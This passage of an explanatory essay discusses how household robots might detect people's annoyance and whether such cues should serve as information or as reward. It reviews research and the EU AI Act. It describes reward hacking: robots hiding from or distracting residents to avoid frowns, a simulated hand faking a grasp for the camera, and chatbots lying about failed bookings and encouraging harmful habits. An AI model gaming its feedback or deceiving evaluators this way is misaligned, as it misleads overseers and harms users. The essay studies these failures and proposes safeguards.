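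So people often noticed a mistake without visibly reacting to it. The button may partly explain this, since someone who can press it to report a mistake has less need to frown. Participants also probably expected mistakes, the mistakes had no consequences for them, and the robot never responded to their expressions. A resident might react more visibly if the robot was about to put away photographs they wanted.

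### Watching all the time

A series of public contests uses longer recordings to test detectors. The baseline models in *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (2024) scored slightly above chance on recordings of people with a robot well-being coach. For *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025), Cao, Parreira and colleagues used nearly 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. Two coders marked 414 times the system failed to work as designed, such as by not answering, and 224 times a person tried to correct or interrupt it.

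The organisers' baseline used facial action units, head position, sound and transcribed speech. On three-second windows, it was 83% accurate for errors and 97% for corrections. But only about 11% of windows contained an error and 3% a correction, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been about 89% accurate for errors and 97% for corrections.

A more realistic test ran the baseline on a continuous stream. It found 39.5% of the errors with 163 false alarms, and 29.0% of the corrections with 97 false alarms. Cao, Parreira and colleagues combine hits and mistakes in an F1 score:

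$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of events found, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of events missed. The score of 0.13 for corrections fits a detector that found 9 of 31 corrections, with about one in 12 of its alarms right. The score of 0.24 for errors fits a detector that found 34 of 86 errors, with about one in six of its alarms right.

If the 20 test sessions were of average length, they lasted a little over three hours in total, and the baseline raised a false alarm about every two minutes when used to detect corrections, and more often when used to detect errors. A household robot that paused or asked a question so often would be a nuisance.

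Two teams beat the baseline on both tasks, but the organisers' paper doesn't give their scores. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026) adds the problem of detecting people's reactions before a failure happens. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the baseline in at least one part of the contest.

### What the person wants

In *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots*, Cao, Moon and colleagues (2025) built a robot that responds to spoken interruptions according to their purpose. When someone talks over it, a language model classifies the interruption as agreement, help, a request for clarification or an attempt to take over. The robot may then carry on, answer the question, wrap up or give way.

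Twenty-one people talked with the robot about desert survival and capital punishment. The researchers encouraged interruptions, partly by having the robot talk for about a minute at a time. It handled 104 of 111 interruptions successfully, or 94%. The language model classified only 55 of them, and got 44 right. In another 43 cases the robot gave way because it detected its name or the word "stop", and in the remaining 13 it was about to finish anyway.

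Cao, Moon and colleagues calculate that a robot would have handled 85% of interruptions successfully if it always gave way, and 27% if it ignored them. The 85% may be too low, because it counts giving way to someone who is only agreeing as a failure, but the researchers counted this as a success both times their own robot did it. Classifying intentions therefore improved only modestly on always giving way, which is what three of the participants said they wanted.

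The system detected only speech, so the robot missed seven occasions when somebody silently signalled that they wanted to speak, such as by opening their mouth.

The shop robot in *Breaking the 15% Barrier* does look for silent behaviour. A human operator ran a small humanoid in a Japanese drugstore for six days, and 334 of its 2,178 utterances (15.3%) responded to something a customer did rather than said, most often approaching. The researchers trained a recogniser on nine visible cues, including waving, nodding and walking away. It found 73% of the cues, and 89% of its detections were right. It found 83% of the cases of walking away, the cue closest to a rejection, but half of its detections of that cue were wrong. The researchers gave it each person's exact position in the picture, so it would probably do worse with an automatic person detector.

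They then gave a language model the recognised cues and the operator's and customers' earlier words, and compared the purpose of its next remark with the purpose of the operator's. The two matched 49.1% of the time, compared with 44.0% if the model had always greeted the customer. Because the comparison covered only moments when the operator had spoken, it can't show whether the robot would stay silent at the right times, as a tired resident may want.

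### How people look and how they feel

*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) compared a vision-language model's descriptions of people's emotions with those of outside observers and, in a separate experiment, with the people's own reports. The first experiment used 36 recordings of a robot handing things to or taking them from someone making a bird feeder. Sixty people recruited online each watched three recordings and wrote a sentence or two about the emotions the person was expressing. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, described the same recordings.

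The researchers turned each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity of two lists $a$ and $b$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The average similarity between the model and the observers was 0.860. An older method that combined a facial-emotion classifier with an object detector scored 0.771.

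In the second experiment, 40 people assembled bags of sweets from items that a wheeled robot brought them. In two of the three rounds, the robot stopped too far away during a delivery, by design. After each delivery attempt, the participants wrote down what they were feeling. Similarity between their reports and the model's descriptions averaged only 0.693.

These figures don't mean that the model was right 86% and 69% of the time, since the older method averaged 0.771 even though its outputs included phrases as uninformative as "neutral person". When the vision-language model had to choose a single emotion word, it scored 0.808, not significantly better than the facial classifier's 0.799. Much of the vision-language model's advantage therefore came from describing the situation.

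The drop from 0.860 to 0.693 also has more than one possible cause. The tasks differed, and participants described their feelings only after each delivery, when they might have remembered or explained them differently. Hong and colleagues report no descriptions by observers of the second set of recordings, which would have helped separate these causes. Still, their main explanation is plausible, because the model's input is roughly what an observer sees, and Janssens and colleagues' raters could not tell from video when people thought the robot had made a mistake.

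Of the 40 participants, 31 preferred a robot apology adapted to the model's description over a fixed one. But similarity was about the same for those who preferred the adapted apology (0.697) and those who didn't (0.678). People may like a robot that appears to notice their feelings even when it gets them wrong. The adapted apologies did not restore the trust the robot had lost by failing.

#### What a detector learns from its labels

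To train a detector, researchers give it examples with labels, which are the answers it should learn to produce. If observers supply the labels, the detector learns to estimate

$$P(\text{an observer says "annoyed"} \mid \text{video})$$

whereas the robot needs $P(\text{the resident is annoyed} \mid \text{video})$. The two differ whenever people hide annoyance or look annoyed for another reason.

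Suppose a resident is annoyed on 20 evenings out of 100. Observers recognise the annoyance on ten of them and wrongly see it on eight of the other 80. A detector that reproduced all their labels would score 100% when tested against them, but its hit rate for real annoyance would be 0.5 and its false-alarm rate 0.1. At those rates, it would not help the living-room robot that can ask.

The studies used several kinds of label.

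| Study | Who supplied the labels | What a perfect detector would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Janssens and colleagues | The person, by pressing a button | When the person thinks the robot has made a mistake |
| Cao, Parreira and colleagues | Two coders watching recordings | When the robot departs from its design, or when somebody visibly tries to correct it |
| *Breaking the 15% Barrier* | Annotators watching customers | Which visible movement a customer is making |
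| Hong and colleagues, first experiment | Online observers | What emotion the person seems to express |
| Hong and colleagues, second experiment | The person, in writing | What emotion the person reports |

Observers can agree with each other and still miss a person's annoyance. The coders in Cao, Parreira and colleagues' study agreed completely on ten sessions after discussing their differences, but they could mark a correction only when somebody visibly or audibly made one. An annoyed person who sat still would count as an example of nothing being wrong.

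Politeness can distort people's own reports too, and asking people during an activity can change how they behave. For deference, it might be more useful to ask "Would you like the robot to carry on?" than "How do you feel?", because someone annoyed at the robot may still want it to finish, and a contented person may want it gone. In a simulator, the designer can set the resident's state and preference exactly, but still has to decide how often each state should show.

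### Why good and bad results can both be right

Stiber and colleagues' robot had advantages a household robot often wouldn't. It worked with one person at a time on a short task, and it considered reactions only during or just after its own movements. *RFM-HRI* (2026), which presents recordings of people's reactions to a medical robot's failures, notes that the dataset behind Stiber's detector marks when each error and reaction began and ended. Such data can train a detector to recognize reactions around an error, but may include little of the frowning, stretching and scratching that people do on a quiet evening.

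Continuous watching is much harder because reactions are rare. A detector might have a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 for each three-second window. About 88% of its alarms would be right if half the windows contained a reaction, but only about 19% would be if 3.3% did, as with corrections in the 2025 contest. A four-hour evening has 4,800 windows, so the detector would raise about 480 false alarms even if nothing annoyed the resident. A robot could reduce that number by requiring several positive windows in a row, but it would then miss a brief reaction such as a single sigh.

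The strength of the reaction also matters. A robot arm that fetches the wrong pipe holds up the job, whereas an irrelevant remark about a recipe may not make anyone frown. In Janssens and colleagues' robot conversations, the detector examined known moments, so its failure wasn't due to having to watch continuously. Weak reactions probably explain more of it, since the same approach worked on clips of clear confusion.

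Janssens and colleagues also recorded people from the front, so camera position doesn't explain the difference between these studies. But it is another problem for home robots, because the resident in the armchair has turned away and a low robot vacuum may see little more than people's feet. *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem with a camera worn around the neck, which reconstructs a bystander's facial expression from below the chin. This method detected robot errors better than standard facial analysis or ordinary video, and it worked especially well when trained on data from the same person. However, few residents would want to wear a camera for their robot.

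A detector may also become less accurate as people get used to the robot. *Signal or 'Noise'* cites earlier findings that people's reactions change as they spend time with a robot, and that repeated errors affect which signals people show. Most of the experiments here lasted less than an hour, so a resident's reactions could be quite different after a hundred evenings with the robot.

### Cameras and microphones at home

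A robot would need to keep its camera and microphone on for most of its time near people to catch a frown or a two-second sigh. At 30 frames per second, the rate of the facial measurements in the 2025 contest, four hours of video contains 432,000 images. Some would show guests, children or neighbours who never agreed to take part.

Sending the images to a company's servers also adds a delay. Hong and colleagues' cloud-based model took 6.8 seconds to respond. In the shop study, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 6.6 seconds to describe a two-second clip, while the researchers' own recogniser, running on a PC with a graphics card, made about eight predictions per second. A small recogniser in the home could therefore be faster. It could also be more private, passing on only a label such as "walked away" and deleting the images at once.

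Cao, Parreira and colleagues protected participants' privacy by releasing measurements of their faces and voices instead of the recordings. But a year of such measurements from one living room could still reveal periods when somebody was often upset. A robot would collect less sensitive information if it analysed only direction and posture, and only while it was working, than if it analysed faces all evening.

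### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes facial images and characteristic ways of moving. Recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression or gesture, such as a frown or smile, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

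The law therefore treats the three hidden states differently. Annoyance is an emotion and a change of plan is an intention, so a robot that inferred either from the resident's face or posture would probably fall under the definition. A robot that detected only tiredness might not. A robot might also fall outside the definition if it noticed that the resident had turned away and gave them more room without concluding that they were annoyed.

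The Act doesn't ban emotion recognition in private homes, but Annex III lists it as a high-risk use, so providers must meet requirements such as those on risk management, data quality and human oversight. These requirements were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027.

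Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. The Act doesn't require a resident who uses a robot for purely personal purposes to warn a guest. EU data-protection law similarly exempts household activities, but the exemption doesn't cover a manufacturer that collects the recordings for its own purposes.

The legal position is different when a resident has a paid carer, because the home is also the carer's workplace. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly and the exceptions narrowly. The exceptions don't cover general monitoring of stress or well-being. If a care agency brought in a robot that judged whether its carers were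 annoyed, the ban would very probably apply.

The law is less clear when the resident owns the robot and it happens to see the carer. The resident may be using it for personal purposes but may also be the carer's employer, and the Act doesn't specifically cover this situation. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business may use some emotion recognition on its customers, provided that the system doesn't track employees. By analogy, the robot might be allowed to interpret the resident's expressions if it reliably excluded the carer.

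Leaving the carer out is awkward because the robot would have to tell the two people apart, perhaps by recognising their faces. A simpler precaution is to switch off emotion recognition whenever the carer is in the home. The robot could still respond to spoken requests and keep out of the carer's way, since neither requires inferring how the carer feels.

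## Should a sign of annoyance be information for the robot or part of its reward?

Once a robot can detect a sigh, even unreliably, its designer has to decide how to use the sigh in training. One option is to treat it as information, so the policy observes the sigh but the reward depends on what the resident actually wants, which the simulation includes because somebody set it. The other is to make it part of the reward, so the robot loses points whenever the resident sighs or frowns.

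The living-room example shows that treating a sigh as information can differ greatly from making it part of the reward. In that example, the robot earned 1 point for working when it was welcome and lost 3 when it was not. Suppose the designer instead awards 1 point for finishing the job and deducts 4 if the robot detects a sigh. Finishing on an evening with a sigh then scores −3, the same as an unwelcome job did before, so the two rewards look almost the same. With the earlier hit rate of 0.7 and false-alarm rate of 0.1, a sigh occurs on 22% of evenings, and the averages are as follows.

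| What the robot does | Average score if sighs lose points | Average value to the resident |
|---|---|---|
| Works in the room and ignores sighs | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Works in the room and stops at a sigh | −0.10 | 0.54 |
| Works where it can't detect sighs | 1 | 0.2 |

The considerate policy gets the lowest score because the robot loses 4 points before it can respond to a sigh, and stopping then also forfeits the point for the job. The deduction would teach the robot to stop if the chance of another sigh exceeded 25%, but working out of earshot would still score higher. The last row assumes that the resident minds unseen work just as much, as they would if they wanted the photographs left on the table.

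*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a test for this kind of problem and illustrates it with a household robot that cleans three rooms. A robot can exploit a substitute reward when that reward ranks two choices in the opposite order from the true reward. If a robot loses reward for each sigh it hears, for instance, working out of earshot could score higher than stopping when the person sighs, even though the true reward ranks stopping higher.

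In the first design, by contrast, the robot has an incentive to stay within earshot. If it moves out of earshot, it loses the cue and its average falls from 0.54 to 0.2.

### Rewards from faces

The second design grew out of training agents with button presses. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed TAMER, a method in which a person watches a software agent and presses one key to approve of its actions and another to disapprove. The agent learns a function $\hat{R}_H(s,a)$ that predicts the person's feedback on action $a$ in situation $s$. In the original version, it then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. People press the keys a lot at first and much less later, so researchers looked for a signal that wouldn't tire people.

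Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, studied facial expressions as feedback for a learning agent. They recruited 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, and kept the data of 498. Each visitor spent up to 15 minutes using keypresses to train an agent to play a version of Super Mario while a camera filmed their face. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would also train the agent, although only the keypresses did. They also showed some visitors a leaderboard of their family's or friends' scores.

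Afterwards, a neural network classified each keypress as approval or disapproval from the two seconds of video around it. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The network was right 66% of the time for people who had neither the instruction nor the leaderboard, and 78% for people who had both. The instruction seems to have made people exaggerate their reactions.

Li and colleagues then retrained the agents offline on these predictions instead of the keypresses. In three of the four groups, the agents did only a little better than with random feedback. In the group with the 78% accuracy, the agents reached a game score of around 10, compared with around 20 for a perfect reading of approval and disapproval. So learning from faces alone is possible, but it worked best with people who were competing and had been told to use their faces. The network also used the keypresses to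 identify when to read faces, and a household robot wouldn't have them.

Some physical robots have used expressions as reward too. Li and colleagues describe a robot tutor that spent two months with 34 preschool children and learned from a reward based on how positive and engaged their faces looked. Holding a child's attention is close to the purpose of a tutor's job, but a tidying robot that holds the resident's attention may be a nuisance.

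### EMPATHIC

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use reactions from people who aren't trying to teach the robot, which they call implicit feedback. The researchers first record people watching a task with known rewards, and learn from the recordings what the reactions mean. They then use what they learned to interpret reactions in a task whose rewards the robot doesn't know.

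For the first stage, 17 people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around a small grid. The taxi earned 6 points for a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Each viewer's payment, in poker chips on the table, rose and fell with the taxi's score, which gave them a reason to care. The researchers told viewers only that they were recording reactions for research. Software extracted facial action units and head movements, and a neural network learned to predict from them which of the three events had just happened. The network's input included nothing about the taxi, so in principle the mapping could work for any task.

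Cui and colleagues first tested whether faces held enough information by having six of the researchers try the task themselves. The six watched the recordings beside a disguised version of the game and ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. Their rankings had an average Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.21. For three objects, $\tau$ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by three, so they ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Only one of the six did clearly better than chance.

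The second stage had three tests:

- On taxi recordings held back from training, the network ranked the objects significantly better than chance.
- Ten new people, friends of the researchers, watched a taxi that learned from their faces as it drove. In nine sessions it did better than a taxi acting at random, but in only three did it become fairly sure that passengers were best. The test was informal, since the pandemic had moved it into people's homes and nobody was paid.
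- Fourteen of the original viewers watched a real robot arm sort cans into a recycling bin. The network ranked eight of the arm's movements by how positive the viewers looked, and its ranking agreed well with the true one ($\tau = 0.70$).

The last result often interests roboticists most, because the mapping had come from a cartoon taxi. But the arm learned nothing from the mapping. It repeated movements that the researchers had programmed, and the network evaluated them afterwards.

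The taxi that learned as it drove did not treat a happy face as points, either. It considered the possible rankings of the three objects, and updated its belief in each ranking $m$ after an event $q$ and a reaction $x$:

$$P(m \mid q, x) \propto P(q \mid x, m)\,P(m)$$

The taxi then drove according to the most likely ranking. A frown after it hit a parked car lowered parked cars in that ranking. The taxi got no reward for preventing the frown itself, so this test is closer to treating annoyance as information than to making it part of the reward, even though people often cite the framework as learning reward from faces.

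Smiles made up a large share of the reactions but were not strongly associated with either good or bad events. Cui and colleagues point out that several earlier systems counted every smile as approval. People laughed more when the robot in Weidemann and Rußwinkel's experiment fumbled more, so a robot rewarded for laughter might learn to fumble more.

### Later work

*REACT* (2024) provides two datasets of people's reactions to robots, along with their explicit ratings. It also found preliminary evidence that knowing the history of an interaction makes a reaction easier to interpret. The taxi's network did not use that history.

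Others have replaced the face with the brain. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used a response that electrodes on the scalp can pick up when a person notices an error. A classifier estimates the probability $p$ of that response, and the robot receives

$$r_t = 1 - p$$

alongside points for completing the task and penalties for collisions. A simulated arm had to move a can past obstacles. Late in training it succeeded in 39% of trials, compared with 54% for an arm with a detailed hand-written reward and none for an arm with only the task points and penalties. Nobody watched this arm, however. The brain signals were recordings of 12 people who had watched another robot, so the experiment couldn't show whether the arm would learn to affect its viewer. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned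 Robot Control* (2025) pursues the same idea.

That formula gives the robot the maximum reward when the person notices nothing wrong, even if that is because they are looking away. Brain signals are harder to fake than a smile, but the robot still benefits from working unseen.

Several 2025 systems that read people's reactions, including Stiber and colleagues' robot arm, used them to decide when to pause and ask. The reactions gave the robot information but were not part of its reward.

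### How a robot could avoid the frown

Suppose the robot in the living room loses points whenever the resident shows annoyance. It could wait until the resident goes to make tea and then clear the photographs. It could keep its camera pointed away from the resident while the vacuum cleaner drowns out any sigh. Or it could put on the resident's favourite programme and tidy while they watch. Each of these would raise its score, even though the photographs would still end up in a drawer.

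The robot wouldn't need to understand any of this. If it happened to be facing the wall on evenings when it lost fewer points, training would make it face the wall more often. A robot that plans ahead has more ways to avoid losing points, since it can leave the room now to avoid a frown in ten minutes. Li and colleagues' agents considered only the next piece of feedback, which would have limited them to tricks that work immediately.

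In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made a similar argument about an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If it is rewarded for an office free of messes, it might switch off its vision, or "simply hide when humans are around" so that nobody can point out new messes. This was a thought experiment, and the argument about annoyance in household robots still is.

It is also hard to tell evasion from good manners. A robot should withdraw when its noise annoys someone, and vacuuming the bedroom while the resident rests in the living room may be exactly what they want. The difference is whether the resident would still object if they knew what the robot was doing, which a score based on sighs can't measure.

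### Systems that learned to influence their feedback

In the closest demonstration, which OpenAI described in 2017, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by choosing which of two video clips looked better. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) states more generally that rewards learned from human feedback avoid the most obvious mistakes in hand-written rewards but can still be exploited, even in simple environments.

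*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses what happens when the person giving feedback sees only part of what a system does. In its simplified examples, an assistant runs commands on a computer and the evaluator reads a log. Under some conditions, training favours commands that keep error messages out of the log, but under others it favours a needlessly detailed log, because the evaluator would otherwise underrate the work. A household robot might similarly learn to hide a broken cup or to make its tidying needlessly conspicuous.

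The most detailed experiments are with chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool, and they tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted the failure. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. In the household example, these responses correspond to clearing the photographs out of sight and talking the resident out of wanting them.

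In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits. When only 2% of users would reward it, the model learned to recognise those users from details of their background and encouraged them. It behaved properly with nearly everybody else, so an average across users would barely have shown the problem.

Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble, used language models to play the users, and conceded that one setting was unrealistic. The experiments therefore show that training can produce this behaviour, but give little evidence of how often it would. A chatbot also starts out able to lie, while a tidying robot would have to discover evasions by chance, although some, such as turning a camera away, are easy to discover.

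### The case for using reactions anyway

The first design needs a reward that depends on what the resident wants, and nothing in a real home supplies one. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, Akalin and Loutfi (2021) note that people give less explicit feedback as training goes on, because they get bored or tired, and that social signals take no extra effort because people show them anyway. They also say that relevant human behaviour is hard to simulate. A robot that learned only from simulated residents may be wrong about the real one, whose reactions may be the only regular evidence of the mistake.

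This is a good argument for using reactions, but "no extra effort" leaves out some of the burden on the resident. The resident has to be annoyed before the robot can learn from it. Once they know how it learns, they may also start to put on reactions for the robot, as Li and colleagues' visitors did, and Cui and colleagues warn that people might manipulate a robot in this way. Having to be careful about their expressions at home is another burden.

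The argument also doesn't depend on making annoyance part of the robot's reward. The robot can treat a sigh as evidence of what the resident wants, as the learning taxi did with a frown, and this handles missing evidence better. In the living-room example, an evening without a sigh was reason enough to carry on only if the robot would have heard one. If the vacuum cleaner was running, the silence isn't evidence either way, and the robot should ask.

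### Remedies

In a simulator, the best remedy is to reward the robot according to the resident's hidden preference, which is already available there, and to show it the cues only as observations. Making the cues part of the reward would be most dangerous in simulation, because a robot with millions of practice evenings has far more chances to find ways of avoiding signs of annoyance without satisfying the resident than one that hears two sighs a week. However, a company that pooled the experience of 10,000 robots hearing two sighs a week would get about a million sighs a year and face much the same risk.

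The designer still has to choose which hidden quantity to reward. If the reward depends on the resident's mood, and the simulated mood improves when the resident watches television or leaves the room, the robot can earn reward by turning on the television or driving them out. It is safer to reward the robot for doing what the resident wanted done with the photographs, and to define the reward so that distracting the resident doesn't change it. If the resident really changes their mind, the reward should follow the new preference, unless the robot talked them into it.

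If a robot must learn from people's reactions at home, it should at least not benefit when those reactions are missing. *Monitored Markov decision processes* model this problem mathematically. The true reward exists at every step, but the robot observes it only some of the time. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The robot stops receiving rewards, but its task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

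Their algorithm tries to observe every reward it can, and assumes the lowest possible value for any it has never observed. Applied to the sigh penalty, this would score unseen work at −3 instead of 1, so the robot would stop taking the photographs out of the resident's sight. But it might also refuse to vacuum an empty house, where nobody can react, even though many residents would most like it done then. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) considers predicting the missing reward instead. If the robot predicted that unseen work would draw as many sighs as work in the room, it would expect a reward of 0.12 either way and gain nothing by hiding. Neither method fixes the sigh penalty's other fault, that stopping at a single sigh still scores less than ignoring it.

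A cruder remedy is to deduct points whenever the robot loses sight of the resident. Like Habitat's navigation reward, this would teach the robot to follow a resident who wanted to be alone, and it would require keeping the camera on all evening. It also wouldn't solve the problem of distraction, because the robot could keep the resident in view while they enjoyed a television programme and it emptied the table.

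Penalising the tricks themselves may not work well either. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the chatbot's training, its harmful behaviour hardly decreased, although it did better on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations helped more, but sometimes left subtler manipulation behind.

Asking people directly is a better check. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a cleaning robot could ask people whether they had lost anything, though perhaps not often. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) includes asking as an action that reveals a reward the robot otherwise wouldn't see. For the photographs, the question should come the next day, when the resident has seen the table. An earlier answer could mislead, just as the chatbot's false bookings earned good ratings only until somebody tried to travel. The robot shouldn't choose when to ask, because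 it could learn to ask after its best evenings.

Asking the resident one question a week, on a randomly chosen evening, gives 52 answers a year. If the robot is unwelcome on one evening in five, about ten of those answers will be about evenings when it should have stayed away. Ten is far too few to train a policy. But if the resident objects to what the robot did on most of those ten evenings, and the robot has recorded hardly any sighs all year, its owner has good reason to suspect that it has been working where it can't hear the sighs.

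## Which signals would a simulator need at minimum?

A designer can reward the robot for doing what the resident wants and show it the cues only as observations. The designer still has to choose which cues to simulate. Adding every sigh, shrug and raised eyebrow would be expensive, and many of them would teach the robot nothing. A policy can learn deference from a simulated cue if five conditions hold:

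1. A hidden state causes the cue, and the robot's actions change that state.
2. The robot's sensors register the cue.
3. The robot's response to the cue affects its reward.
4. The cue is noisy and varies between people.
5. No cleaner signal makes the cue redundant.

These conditions follow from how reinforcement learning works, and they are a proposal rather than an established checklist.

### What a policy learns when a condition fails

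If the simulator plays sighs at random, the policy learns to ignore them. A subtler problem arises if each avatar starts the evening annoyed or calm and stays that way whatever the robot does. The robot can still learn to leave when it hears a sigh, provided that leaving earns more reward on the annoyed evenings. But it can't learn that a fifth interruption does more harm than the first, or that it might be welcome again after fifteen quiet minutes. Tiredness is a partial exception to condition 1. A tidying robot rarely tires anyone out, so tiredness only has to change how the person takes the robot's actions.

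Some simulators of chatbot users have begun to include such a state. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulator generates a hidden evaluation of the assistant's latest answer before it writes the user's next message. The evaluation includes a thought about whether the answer met the user's expectations. A household simulator could generate a similar evaluation before it produces a posture or a sound.

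When the sensors miss the cue (condition 2), the robot learns whichever action scores best on average. In the living-room example, a robot that cannot ask learns to carry on every evening. If an unwelcome job lost 5 points instead of 3, carrying on would average $0.8 - 0.2 \times 5 = -0.2$, and the robot would learn to stop every evening. Someone who watched it only on evenings when the job was unwelcome might mistake this for deference.

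If the reward doesn't depend on what the resident wants (condition 3), the policy may ignore the cue or use it for something else. For example, a robot rewarded only for putting objects away could learn to speed up when it detects a slump, because a slumped resident usually stays in the chair and leaves the way to the table clear.

If a cue has no noise (condition 4), the robot learns to trust it too much. Suppose every avatar sighs whenever the robot is unwelcome, and only then. The robot learns to stop at a sigh and carry on without one. In a real home, where sighs are less reliable, it would often carry on when it should have asked. If all avatars behave alike, the robot also never has to learn what is normal for a particular person.

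Simulated people can also give signals at badly wrong rates. *Prompts versus Rules* (2026) audited τ-Voice, which simulates people talking to a voice assistant. The simulated people interrupted 219 times in 346 of the assistant's turns, but made listener sounds such as "mm-hm" only 13 times in 1,277 opportunities. Hardly any firm rates exist for household cues, so a designer would do better to give each avatar its own rates, drawn from a wide range, than to use one figure for all of them.

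Condition 5 fails when the robot can get the same information more easily. *HODAgent* (2026), a benchmark for humanoid robots that carry out people's requests, simulates a user who acts through dialogue and can make a request, clarify it, ask for a recap or end the service. A robot trained only with such a user has little reason to watch posture, because the user will say whatever matters. A sigh is useful only if the avatar sometimes speaks up late or not at all. Designers can also reveal the avatar's state by accident. If tired avatars always start the evening in the armchair and rested ones at the door, the robot can learn to tell them apart by starting position and ignore their slumped posture.

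### A small model of annoyance

The following model shows how a simulator might connect the robot's actions to a sigh. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from an experiment. An intrusion is anything the robot does that disturbs the resident, such as passing close to the chair. Annoyance after $n$ intrusions is

$$A_n = \min\big(1,\; 0.9\,A_{n-1} + 0.2\,(1 + f)\big)$$

where $f$ is the resident's tiredness and $A_0 = 0$. The chance of a sigh after each intrusion is

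$$P(\text{sigh}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6A_n - 4)}}$$

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. The table compares a rested resident ($f = 0$) with a tired one ($f = 0.5$).

| Intrusions | Annoyance, rested | Chance of a sigh, rested | Annoyance, tired | Chance of a sigh, tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
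| 3 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

What the robot can infer from a sigh depends on how often it has already intruded. Suppose that rested and tired evenings are equally common. A sigh after the second intrusion raises the chance that the resident is tired from 50% to 70%. A sigh after the fourth raises it only to 62%, because by then many rested people would sigh too. Silence lowers the chance to 43% after the second intrusion and to 20% after the fourth. A policy therefore needs some memory of its own behaviour to use the cue well.

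The model would violate condition 5 if every resident were equally tired. The robot could then calculate a resident's annoyance exactly by counting its own intrusions, and would have no reason to listen for sighs. Annoyance must therefore depend on both the robot's actions and something the robot can't observe, which is tiredness in this model but could also be a bad telephone call.

The model also needs a way for annoyance to fade, since the formula changes it only when the robot intrudes. Suppose annoyance also falls by 10% in every quiet minute. Ten quiet minutes would then lower a rested resident's annoyance from 0.69 to 0.24, and the chance of a sigh from 53% to 7%, so the robot could learn that withdrawing helps. Another fault is that a tired resident whom the robot leaves alone sighs no more than a rested one, which is probably untrue of real people.

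#### Frustration in shared chores

In *User-Aware Collaborative Learning in Human-Robot Interactions*, Gucsi, Tuyen and colleagues (2025) give a robot a more detailed model of this kind, which estimates how frustrated a person is likely to be during a shared task. In their model, frustration comes from interruptions, which are questions from the robot, and errors, which are help that doesn't suit the person. One of their examples of an error is a robot that offers to vacuum when somebody wants to relax.

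Each past interruption $q$ has a base cost $c(q)$, which fades with the time $t(q)$ since it happened. The total interruption frustration is

$$S = \sum_q c(q)\,\beta^{\,t(q)}, \qquad I = \frac{1 - \alpha^{S}}{1 - \alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 1.26 - 0.05\,w$$

where $\beta$ is at most 1 and $w$ is the person's willingness to be interrupted, from 1 to 10. If $S$ is 5, the frustration $I$ is about 7.6 for the least willing person and 3.1 for the most willing. Errors follow a similar formula, with patience in place of willingness and an extra factor for how far the task was from completion. Each simulated user also has a tolerance limit and stops working with the robot on reaching it.

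In the small model, each intrusion adds a little less annoyance than the one before, whoever the resident is. In Gucsi and colleagues' model, this is true only for willing people, while each interruption adds more annoyance than the last for unwilling people. Their version seems more realistic for someone who is running out of patience. But their model keeps each person's willingness and patience fixed, whereas tiredness in the small model can change from one evening to the next.

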